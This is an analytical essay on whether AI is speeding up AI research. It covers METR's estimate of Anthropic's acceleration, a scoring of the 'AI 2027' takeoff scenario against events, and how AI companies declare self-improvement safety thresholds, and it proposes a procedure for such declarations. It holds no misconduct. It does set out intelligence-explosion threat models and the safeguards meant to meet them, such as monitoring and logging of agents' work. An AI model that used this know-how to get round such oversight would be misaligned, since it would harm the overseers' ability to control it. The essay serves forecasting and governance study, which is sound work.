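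Naam relied heavily on OpenAI's records. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time. Their 80% time horizon was about 15 minutes, compared with the four hours he expected from benchmark scores. He also cited a chart from Anthropic in which AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none autonomously. He expects autonomous self-improvement to arrive eventually, but with diminishing returns.

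Noahpinion lists four premises behind his case. METR's November report affects them differently:

- **No sign of acceleration yet.** METR's estimate contradicts this for Anthropic, though OpenAI found only a small increase in its own pace.
- **AI can automate only short pieces of research.** This may still be true, but it matters less than Naam thought. METR heard that most of the gain at Anthropic came from AI assisting people, which doesn't require long autonomous tasks.
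- **Research has diminishing returns.** METR saw no strong ones that would stop progress within a year, but the evidence is redacted.
- **Faster progress needs far more chips and money.** METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. That doesn't cover all spending, and Hyperdimensional mentions critics who think Anthropic's growth comes from spending on computing that is rising even faster.

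The change in the first premise is large enough to alter Naam's conclusion. If AI alone makes Anthropic's progress 1.6 times as fast, as METR's best guesses imply, and that pace lasts, the strength of the loop is about 0.38. To reach 1, where the acceleration would sustain itself, the loop would have to be 2.7 times as strong, rather than the 5 to 10 times Naam estimates. If AI alone doubled the pace, the loop would need to be only twice as strong. These figures are rough, because a sudden improvement in AI tools can raise the pace for a while even when the loop is weak. Both still put the loop below 1, so Naam could be right that the acceleration doesn't yet sustain itself, even if he overestimates the gap.

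### Three tests to set in advance

**Successive doubling times.** The lab chooses a fixed level of capability and records the date each time the computing needed to reach it halves, which is one doubling of efficiency. At *r* = 1.5 and with AI doing all the research, the first doubling takes 6 months and the fourth takes 3. If each measured doubling time is off by about a month, the difference is about twice its margin of error. At *r* = 1.2, Davidson and Houlden's median, the fourth doubling takes 4.2 months, and the lab could easily miss the change in 20 months of data. The observer should also record chips and staff. If either grows faster than before, shorter doubling times no longer count as evidence that the acceleration sustains itself.

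**Uplift while hardware growth holds steady.** Rising uplift doesn't show that the acceleration sustains itself, because even progress at a steady, faster pace requires uplift to rise. The cut-off should be a minimum gain in research effort per point on the index, which is about 15% at *r* = 1. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's staff reported that the best internal model in October gave them twice the uplift of Claude Mythos 5. If research effort also doubled, it would meet the cut-off only if the newer model scored less than 4.5 points higher on the index. If the newer model was as good as Claude Fable 5.2, it scored about 11 points higher, and research effort grew by only 6% per point.

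Uplift can also rise because a lab runs many more agents, so the test should hold constant the computing power that agents use. It also should not rely on volunteers. In METR's (2026) trial with newer tools, some developers refused to work without AI, and cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also changed who took part.

If a lab stops adding people and chips and the loop's strength is below 1, each doubling should take longer than the last. With a strength of 0.5 and *r* at 1, each would take 1.4 times as long as the one before. If the strength is above 1, doublings should keep getting shorter. No leading lab is likely to freeze its inputs on purpose, but a hiring freeze or a delayed data centre could provide the same evidence. Freezing a single team would be less useful, because chips elsewhere in the lab would keep improving its agents.

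Evaluators should state which capability each of the three tests covers. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow abilities, such as writing efficient code, than in all the abilities the economy needs. A lab could pass a test on tasks that a computer can check, even if its progress isn't speeding up in other areas.

### Signs in the wider economy

The economist William Nordhaus asked a similar question about the whole economy in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). In his model, the answer depends on whether information, such as computing and software, can easily replace conventional inputs such as labour. If it can, cheap computing takes over a growing share of production, and growth keeps accelerating. Nordhaus checked economic data for signs of this, such as faster productivity growth and a rising share of income going to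 capital, and concluded that a singularity was not near.

His data predate today's AI, but later evidence hasn't yet overturned the result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

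The economy could still matter to the loop later, because income from AI can pay for more chips and research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this feedback together with the software loop. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. Income from AI can therefore sustain an acceleration that software alone could not. A lab that wants to test the software loop separately has to count chips bought with that income as an outside input.

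## Scoring a dated scenario against events

A scenario makes many dated predictions, so it can be right about revenue, late on benchmarks and wrong about China. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain from mid-2025 to the end of 2027. They said their goal was predictive accuracy.

*AI 2027* is set in the year its writers considered most likely for very advanced AI, but their median forecasts were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* puts Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion at 2028 and suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. Mid-2027 is 27 months after publication and mid-2028 is 39, so Kokotajlo's median implied that events would move at about 70% of the scenario's speed.

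### The predictions and their multipliers

| Scenario date | Predictions that people can check | Speed of algorithmic progress | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI agents appear but few people use them; the leading company is worth $500 billion | – | – |
| Late 2025 | The leading company earns $18 billion a year and builds the largest data centres ever | – | – |
| Early 2026 | AI speeds up the company's own research | 1.5 | 1.25 |
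| Mid-2026 | China starts to merge its AI projects; its best models are six months behind | – | – |
| Late 2026 | The leading company earns $55 billion a year; 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | 1.9 | 1.45 |
| January 2027 | AI nearly matches top experts at research engineering | 3 | 2 |
| March 2027 | Superhuman coder | 4 | 2.5 |
| June 2027 | Most of the company's researchers can no longer contribute usefully | 10 | 5.5 |
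| August 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 13 |
| November 2027 | Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | about 125 |
| December 2027 | Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | about 1,000 |

The third column gives the scenario's "AI R&D progress multiplier". Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, define it as the number of weeks a company would need, without any AI from after 2024, to match one week of algorithmic progress with AI. Algorithmic progress means getting more capability from the same computing power. The multiplier includes the time spent waiting for experiments, so it is much smaller than the speed-up in any one task. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would write code about 100 times as fast but multiply algorithmic progress by only 5. (The scenario itself says 4, so a scorer has to choose one.)

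The multiplier also leaves out growth in computing power, which accounts for the other half of normal progress in the scenario. If computing power grows at its usual rate, a multiplier of *m* makes overall progress (*m* + 1)/2 times as fast. The last column applies this formula.

One critic misread even the early figure of 1.5 as meaning that OpenBrain would progress 50% faster than its competitors. S.K., a forum commenter, pointed out that the figure compares OpenBrain's progress with what it would be without AI assistants.

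### How the authors graded 2025

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (early 2026) assigns a pace to each of the group's own numerical predictions for 2025. A pace of 1 means that events kept up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. The headline figure was about 0.65, and the group judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace.

That headline figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. The authors averaged the predictions within each category and then averaged the categories, which gave 0.58 to 0.66. A simple average of all 15 predictions gave 0.75, and the median was 0.84. They preferred the first method because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they consider less central. That reason is sensible, but the scenario did not set weights in advance.

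The result for time horizons depends on which forecast is used. METR's 80% horizon for coding tasks grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the authors' April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of their published curve, which contained an error. A strict scorer would use the published curve, since readers saw that forecast.

AI's contribution to software research fell furthest short of the prediction. Second Thoughts points out that the authors themselves put it at 17% of the predicted level, and that the 65% mainly reflects measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The 17% is so low because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. By the end of that year, they put its help at about the level they had originally assumed for the scenario's start.

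*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check, was more favorable. It found that nearly every prediction for August 2025 had come true by the end of September, and put progress roughly one month behind the scenario. But the scenario was then only six months old, so a one-month delay meant that events had covered five months of it in six, or 0.83 times the predicted pace. According to the same check, these were also the easiest predictions to verify.

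Dividing the number of months from publication to a scenario event by the pace gives the month when the event would happen at that pace. The scenario's takeoff spans 2027, which is months 21 to 33 after publication. At a pace of 0.65, it would run from month 32 to month 51, or from late 2027 to mid-2029.

In August 2026 the authors raised their estimate of the pace to between 0.7 and 0.9. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also says that they dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, and split one estimate of uplift into two. Events may well have sped up, but the difference between the two gradings doesn't measure by how much, because they cover different predictions. The authors counted public attention to AI as their biggest error, because the survey they had chosen showed no increase. They also saw no sign that China had merged its projects.

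### Forecasts that moved both ways

The authors kept revising their own forecasts while they graded the scenario. In the first row below, Kokotajlo's forecast is for the intelligence explosion and Lifland's is for the superhuman coder. The other rows are for the slightly weaker Automated Coder.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 |
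| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The medians first moved later, then earlier. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened their estimates of the time-horizon doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5, explaining that coding agents had improved faster than they expected. The ranges stayed very wide. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

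The November revision was larger. METR's report was the biggest reason, and helped move Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) from about 2030 to 2027. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the direction of the revision was right but put the chance of a SAR in 2027 at under 50%.

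### Checking "five months ahead"

Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's estimates that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which they say is five months ahead of the scenario. With AI supplying 80% of the increase, METR's overall judgement of 2 does give about 1.7, while its slope ratio of 1.9 gives about 1.6.

The second figure requires a conversion, because 1.7 refers to overall progress and the scenario's multipliers refer to algorithms alone. By the scenario's formula, an overall speed of 1.7 requires an algorithmic multiplier of 2.4. OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 1.9 at the end of 2026 to 3 in January 2027, so it passes 2.4 around the turn of the year, two months after the November update, or three months after the October models that METR assessed. Comparing 1.7 directly with the scenario's 1.9 for the end of 2026 would make Anthropic appear to be about on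 schedule.

A five-month lead would put Anthropic level with OpenBrain in April 2027, when OpenBrain's overall progress is at least 2.5 times as fast as normal. The simple conversion therefore supports a smaller lead. Lifland and colleagues said they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, but thought these were very unlikely to undermine their main conclusions.

METR's uncertainty matters more than this difference. With the same 80% share, a total speed-up of 1.3 would put Anthropic where OpenBrain was in early 2026, more than six months behind schedule. A speed-up of 3 would put Anthropic where OpenBrain was in about February 2027, three months ahead.

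Research speed can be ahead of the scenario while capability is behind. The authors' own grading in August showed events moving more slowly than in the scenario, and a few months of faster research would not close that gap immediately. The new estimate surprised them too. Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the most aggressive of theirs, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November.

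### What critics compare

The scenario implied that by July 2026 AI would complete tasks of about 11 hours with 80% reliability. That is 44 times as long as Naam's figure of 15 minutes for real research tasks at OpenAI. In November, Naam added Google's figure of about nine minutes and estimated that the scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

He acknowledged that the comparison is not like for like. The scenario's curve forecasts results on METR-style tasks, so it is fairer to test it against METR's measurements. In the spring of 2026, METR estimated an 80% time horizon of about three hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

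Naam's numbers cast more doubt on the scenario's next step, from benchmark horizon to superhuman coder. The scenario forecasts a superhuman coder at a horizon of a little over a year on METR-style tasks, which it assumes would correspond to about four months on real ones, a threefold gap. If the true gap is tenfold or more, AI could reach the required benchmark horizon on time and still be unable to replace human coders.

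The timeline model behind the scenario has a separate weakness. It starts with a horizon of 30 minutes and a doubling time of four months, and assumes each doubling is 15% easier than the last. If each doubling also takes 15% less time, the horizon becomes infinite within 27 months.

The horizon reaches a working year of 2,000 hours after 12 doublings, which take 23 months and end in March 2027. If the horizon had started at 15 seconds instead of 30 minutes, the same formula would give a date less than three months later. If every doubling took four months, the date would be spring 2029. The forecast therefore depends much more on the assumption that each doubling takes 15% less time than the last than on the measured starting point. The authors later said that disagreement over this kind of assumption was a major weakness of forecasting from time horizons.

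AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) records that in May 2025 Lifland corrected the model in response to feedback, which lengthened his timelines noticeably but not greatly. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced it with a model that put full coding automation three to five years later, largely because it assumed less help from AI before that point. METR's estimate suggests that this change went too far.

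### Why early matches say little about later stages

The predictions for 2025 and 2026 mostly extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027, the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research by larger and larger factors, and the authors said their uncertainty grew substantially at that point.

*Takeoff Forecast* shows how much time those factors have to save. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people alone, with a fixed stock of chips, would need for each step after the superhuman coder. Their medians were about 4 years to reach a SAR, another 19 to reach a superintelligent researcher, and another 95 to reach superintelligence. Their 80% interval for the last step ran from 2.4 years to a million years. The scenario covers all three steps in nine months.

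Correct predictions about revenue or coding agents in 2025 don't test any of those estimates. According to Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a 2,500-fold speed-up could require four improvements, each a remarkable achievement by itself: choosing experiments 10 times better, learning 5 times as much from each, avoiding the bugs that ruin half of them, and running them on a twenty-fifth of the computing power.

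### Weighing rival scenarios

An observation favours one scenario over another only if it is more probable under the first. Suppose that at the start of 2027, Marlow's planners consider three scenarios equally likely. In the first, progress keeps accelerating. In the second, it speeds up once and then holds a steady pace. In the third, it slows down. The planners write down how probable three possible observations are under each scenario, and treat the observations as independent within a scenario.

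| Observation by the end of 2027 | Accelerating | Faster but steady | Slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most programmers use coding agents | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Progress is at least 1.5 times the baseline | 90% | 70% | 10% |
| Each of three efficiency doublings is shorter than the last | 60% | 10% | 2% |

After each observation, the planners multiply each scenario's current probability by the figure in the table, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. For the first observation, the figure is 0.95 in every scenario, so the three remain equally likely. The observation doesn't help the planners tell which scenario is right, even though a supporter of any of them could cite it as a successful prediction.

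The second observation changes the probabilities to 53% for the accelerating scenario, 41% for the steady one and 6% for a slowdown. It nearly rules out a slowdown but barely separates the other two. If the doublings then get shorter, the accelerating scenario rises to 88%. If they don't, it falls to 33% and the steady scenario rises to 58%.

Some of *AI 2027*'s successes are like the first row. For example, it says that OpenBrain has a written specification of how its model should behave. The authors noted in their grading that this was already true when they published, so it was an easy prediction. The scenario's multipliers for mid-2027 would distinguish between the rivals much better, provided that the rivals' numbers are also stated before then.

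### A scoring procedure

1. List every prediction before looking at the results, with its date, its measure and the exact wording. A second person should check that the list includes the awkward ones.
2. Fix the weights. One option is to give each category equal weight, then divide it equally among the predictions in that category.
3. Record how probable each rival scenario made each prediction, and give no credit for anything that all of them expected or that was already true.
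4. Mark a prediction as unresolvable if nobody can get the data. Report the share of unresolvable items instead of dropping them.
5. Set a grace period, such as twice the predicted wait. An event that happens within it is late, and one that doesn't is a miss.
6. Report delays in months as well as the pace. A four-month delay means a pace of about 0.4 for an event due three months after publication, but 0.9 for one due after 33 months.

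Applied to some of the scenario's earlier predictions, the procedure gives mixed results. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real software problems.

| Prediction | Due | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company earns $18 billion a year | Late 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion | Met |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | OpenAI was by October | About four months late |
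| 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | 74.5% then, 81% by the end of the year | Late or missed |
| Rivals are 3 to 9 months behind | Late 2025 | 0 to 2 months | Missed |
| Largest training run grows substantially | Late 2025 | Companies don't publish the figures | Unresolvable |
| China starts to merge its AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign by August 2026 | Not yet met |

A single pace of 0.65 doesn't show the difference between the second row and the fourth. The valuation arrived later than predicted, but a closer race is a different situation from the one in the scenario, where the leader can keep its best models to itself for months.

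### Which way forecasters have erred

Naam doubts that an explosion is near but concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing so too. METR's November estimate surprised even people who follow the field closely, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, while METR estimated about 2 times for Anthropic.

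Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which forecasters erred in both directions. As the AI Futures Project notes, they expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the best score was 81%. They underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

Past underestimates are a good reason to distrust a forecast of slow progress that rests only on its author's caution, but a weaker reason to move every date earlier. METR would not be surprised by a true speed-up of 1.3, and in that case the top of Greenblatt's range would have been right.

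## Declaring a company threshold crossed

AI companies, unlike forecasters, have to decide whether a threshold has been crossed before the data settle the question, because safeguards against the risks of faster research take months to build. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written down in advance how much acceleration or automation would require stronger safeguards.

### The three companies' thresholds

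Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to meet its threshold for automated AI research. In version 3.4, effective 8 July, the first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve at twice the baseline rate.
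2. It is plausible that automated research or engineering explains a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
3. If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

The new rate has to be double each of two baselines. One is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the other is the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. Suppose that without such help, Marlow would expect to gain 12 points a year but once gained 15 a year over three generations. It would have to gain 30 points in a year, because 24 would only double the lower rate. This makes it harder to pass the test by choosing a slow year as the baseline.

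Doubling means making two years of baseline progress in one. In the policy's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute rises ninefold. At double the pace, it would rise 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. If training compute still triples, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress.

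The February version was less clear. It described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic later acknowledged that readers could take this to mean doubling either overall progress or researchers' productivity. Under Cotra's assumptions, doubling researchers' speed raises the overall pace by only about a quarter, so the second reading is much easier to satisfy. The current policy rejects that reading. Anthropic clarified the definition on 2 April and said the update did not significantly change the substance. Five days later, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, with a slope ratio of up to 4.3. Because the clarification came so late, it is hard to show that the definition was independent of the results.

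OpenAI set two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical, in the April 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches Critical if it meets either a leading or a lagging indicator. The leading indicator is an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists. The lagging indicator is that a generation of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

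The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. The company reaches the first when it has used a model to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than historical rates. An earlier edition gave twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example, but this one gives no number. The second level requires a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost.

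| Threshold | Baseline | Measure | Cut-off | Minimum duration | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement | Its research staff | Ability to do their work | All of them, within 5 times the cost | None | Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Expected and fastest past rates without AI help | Overall capabilities; no index named | Twice both rates, observed or expected | None for the new pace; three generations for the past rate | The same |
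| OpenAI, High | Its researchers in 2024 | Help given to each researcher | A very good mid-career engineer each | None | Its leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| OpenAI, Critical | Progress in 2024 | Research ability, or time per generation | Superhuman agent, or one fifth of the time | Several months for the faster pace | The same |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Historical rates | Pace of AI progress | "Substantially" faster | None | Google's internal governance bodies |
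| Google DeepMind, automation | Any Google team that improves AI | Ability to do its work | The whole team, at comparable cost | None | The same |

None of the six thresholds has an outside judge to decide whether it has been crossed. Google DeepMind's acceleration level is the vaguest. It sets no number, so nobody can tell whether the 1.3-fold pace in the company's October report would have reached the level if later scores had confirmed that pace.

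The cut-offs are also much further apart than they look. With Anthropic's baseline of ninefold growth in effective compute a year, twice the normal pace is an 81-fold rise in a year, while OpenAI's five times the normal pace is a 59,000-fold rise. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic as worrying most about a rise of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year, which is about 3 to 10 times the normal pace. Anthropic therefore calls its own threshold "a potential early warning", but twice the normal pace is already close to the bottom of that range. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's true speed-up were already 3.

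### From the February report to the November filings

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report rated the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research as very low, partly because of the staff survey discussed earlier. When METR reviewed the report in May, it found that Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". A bigger flaw was that the argument did not account for a possible large acceleration before full automation. METR agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone.

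The August report, which covered models up to 15 July, dealt with both routes to the threshold. For the replacement route, Anthropic used CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the causes of problems that its staff had already solved. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thought a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. The unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%, Mythos Preview 54.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%. Mythos 5 scored lower than Mythos Preview despite being newer, so gaps of a few points mean little. Model 2's score is far enough below 85% to support Anthropic's view that the model could not yet replace its researchers.

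Zinner quotes Anthropic as reporting that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that the acceleration began in 2025 for reasons other than AI, but it believed its models had become a key factor in sustaining it. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic judged the threshold had not been met, but was less confident of this than before.

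METR later calculated from the private version of the report that the speed-up was 1.97. The public statement that it was below 2 was true, but would also have been true if the speed-up were 1.2. At Anthropic's old trend of 13.6 points a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is 0.4 points, while the uncertainty interval for Mythos 5 alone spanned 8 points, so the scores could not show whether the speed-up was above or below 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

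Anthropic's position then changed within weeks, mostly in documents for its stock-market listing:

| Date in 2026 | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | First filing | Anthropic might recognise a significant acceleration only after it had happened |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had failed to recognise an earlier acceleration in time |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | Progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before |
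| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic had met the threshold |

In the last filing, Anthropic based its determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. It also dropped the earlier filings' statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

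In the statement published by ETV Bharat, McCandlish wrote on 5 November that Anthropic planned to share its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its policy. In the second amendment, Anthropic also promised further reports and said it was still assessing the data and the determination's implications.

### How all of the statements can be true

In the system card, Anthropic assessed whether a single model, Mythos 5.2, could replace its researchers, and judged that it did not seem close. The filing concerns the rate of progress, which depends on several models, including ones that do not yet exist.

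Suppose Marlow's baseline is 14 points a year. Its best model's score has risen 25 points over the past twelve months, or 1.8 times the baseline, so Marlow has not observed a doubling. Its next model is due in three months, and early results suggest it will score 10 points higher than the current one. By then, the twelve-month window will no longer include its first three months, in which Marlow gained 5 points. The expected yearly gain is therefore 25 − 5 + 10 = 30 points, or 2.1 times the baseline. Marlow can truthfully report that the company has met the threshold, although its current model has not.

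The August statement concerned an earlier date than METR's slope ratio of 1.9, which used models up to October. On 6 November, Cotra concluded from METR's report and Anthropic's policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The policy does not specify how certain the doubling has to be, so someone who required a best estimate of at least 2 could disagree.

The condition on causes is also easier to satisfy than it sounds. Anthropic's rule requires only that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and METR's evidence easily meets that standard. The evidence would not meet a rule that required AI alone to double the pace, since METR's best guesses are that AI alone made Anthropic's progress 1.6 or 1.7 times as fast.

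The baseline is harder to defend. METR compared the past year only with Anthropic's earlier progress, but the policy also requires an estimate of the rate Anthropic would expect without AI. If the earlier period was unusually slow, the expected rate would be higher than the earlier one, and the doubling would be less certain. Anthropic has not published either baseline rate it used in November.

### Meeting a threshold by expectation

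If a company can declare a threshold crossed based on what it expects, it does not have to wait months for a faster trend to show up in benchmark scores. A lab that already sees larger gains in its small experiments can act before those gains appear in a finished model.

This advantage is more than theoretical, because Anthropic has admitted that it missed an earlier acceleration. That may have been the speed-up METR dates to October 2025, since in September 2026 Anthropic still thought the jump at Mythos Preview was probably a one-off. If METR's date is right, a rule that required observation alone would have started Anthropic's safeguards most of a year late.

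However, outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a score. METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't share because of Anthropic's redactions. According to Zinner, the filing does not specify which models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. Without a date, the expectation can't be shown to be wrong.

Expectations also give a company more discretion, and it can have incentives either to declare a threshold crossed or to avoid doing so. A company that is selling shares has a legal reason to disclose a risk early and a commercial reason to advertise fast progress. At other times it may prefer not to declare that it expects a doubling, because doing so brings expensive obligations and unwelcome attention. These incentives do not show that Anthropic's November determination was wrong, and METR had independently reached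 a similar estimate of the pace. But the next determination may not coincide with an eleven-week outside investigation.

### What the determination changes at Anthropic

Rodriguez explains that by the time Anthropic meets the threshold, it plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development. Meeting the threshold does not oblige the company to slow down. The policy lists ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour and better internal attempts to break its safeguards. Mowshowitz judged in August that Anthropic was not close to completing all of this, and that even the full list would be insufficient.

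Some of the work may take longer than the remaining warning time. In an update to its safety roadmap, Anthropic said it was sceptical that isolated computer networks would be feasible within the next one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

At this threshold, the policy recommends further measures for the whole industry, including security at roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels and protection against insiders as senior as the chief executive. Anthropic does not promise to follow these recommendations on its own. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz called the February version a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

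A firmer consequence applies when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and has important redactions. Anthropic must then give a nearly complete version to at least one outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company. The reviewer publishes an assessment, including a view on the redactions.

But a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that the model itself crosses the threshold. In November, Anthropic decided that the company had met the threshold but its newest model had not. The policy, read literally, may not yet require the review. Anthropic could close this gap by requiring the review for every model it uses for research once it has declared, based on expectation, that the threshold is met.

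### OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI also reached a self-improvement threshold that month, but in a different way. According to therandomarchivist's blog post *2027*, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI self-improvement on 17 November. Astra was the first model with that rating that OpenAI had released outside the company. OpenAI did not give the rating to GPT-6.2 Sol, which it released at the same time.

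In one of OpenAI's tests, the models rewrote the training process for a small language model. Astra cut the training time by an average of 42.87% and Sol by 14.59%, making training about 1.75 times as fast with Astra's changes and 1.17 times with Sol's. Because the experiments were short and the model was small, the test does not measure how much Astra helps a researcher.

OpenAI's staff survey comes closer to the wording of the High level. If agents are worth 40% of a team, as the median answer implied, six people with agents are worth as much as ten without. Each person then gains the equivalent of two thirds of a colleague, whereas High requires roughly one assistant each. The comparison is rough because the survey asked about earlier agents and a research engineer is not interchangeable with any other colleague.

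The High rating is consistent with OpenAI's finding that its own pace of progress had risen only slightly, because High concerns how much help a model can give, not how fast progress is. The rating is little evidence about the Critical threshold, which requires either a superhuman research agent or a sustained fivefold pace.

OpenAI has also declared a threshold crossed before it was sure. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that in July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High for biological and chemical risk without definitive evidence that it met the definition, then applied the matching safeguards, including closer checks on every prompt about biology. This declaration is easier to test than Anthropic's because it concerns a model that outsiders can already use.

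### A procedure for declaring

The right moment to act depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that a lab has crossed a threshold, *E* the cost of taking a step too early and *L* the cost of failing to take it in time. The step is worth taking when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *E*, which means when

*p* > *E* / (*E* + *L*).

Suppose logging all its agents' work would cost Marlow $10 million if the threshold hasn't been crossed, and not having the logs would cause $190 million in expected damage if it has. Marlow should then start logging once *p* passes 5%. If withholding its best model from its own researchers would cost $600 million when unnecessary and prevent $400 million of damage when needed, Marlow should wait until *p* passes 60% to do so. A single cut-off for both steps would make Marlow act too late on the first or too early on the second.

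Declaring a threshold crossed too early does harm beyond the financial cost. After a few false alarms, staff and governments may ignore a real one, and rivals may speed up when they read that a competitor has doubled its pace. Declaring too late also becomes more harmful as research speeds up, because less time is left for safety checks.

A lab could set out the following procedure before it next assesses its threshold. The numbers are illustrative.

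1. **Warning level.** The lab declares a warning when the chance of a doubled pace passes 10%, or when a leading indicator passes a published cut-off. Anthropic already has a suitable indicator. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes its R&D Automation Index, which uses Epoch AI's scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. A warning could come when Claude leads 50% of the research work, up from 26% in August, or at the first area in which it works autonomously.
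2. **Confirmation level.** The best estimate of the pace is at least twice the baseline in two assessments three months apart. The lower end of the interval is above 1.5 both times, and the result doesn't depend on any one model.
3. **Evidence.** The lab publishes the scores and completion dates of its internal models, its baseline and its estimate of AI's share. If a forecast is too sensitive to publish, the lab gives it to the judge in a sealed file, and the judge publishes it a year later.
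4. **Judge.** An outside panel with access to the unredacted data decides whether the lab has reached the confirmation level. The lab may declare a warning by itself but may not overrule the panel.
5. **Withdrawal.** Every declaration based on expectation includes a number and a date. If the lab misses the forecast and the measured pace stays below 1.5 times the baseline for two further assessments, the panel withdraws the declaration.
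6. **Response.** The lab lists the steps that follow each level, with the estimated cost of taking each one too early or too late.

A testable forecast for Anthropic might be that its best internal model will gain at least 27 points on a single edition of the AECI in the year to 30 June 2027, about twice the old trend.

METR's November estimate would have passed the warning level easily. If the uncertainty around 1.9 roughly follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 implies about a 40% chance that the true ratio is at least 2. Under the invented costs above, that would justify full logging but not withholding the best model. The evidence would not have reached the confirmation level, because the best estimate was below 2 and there had been only one such assessment.

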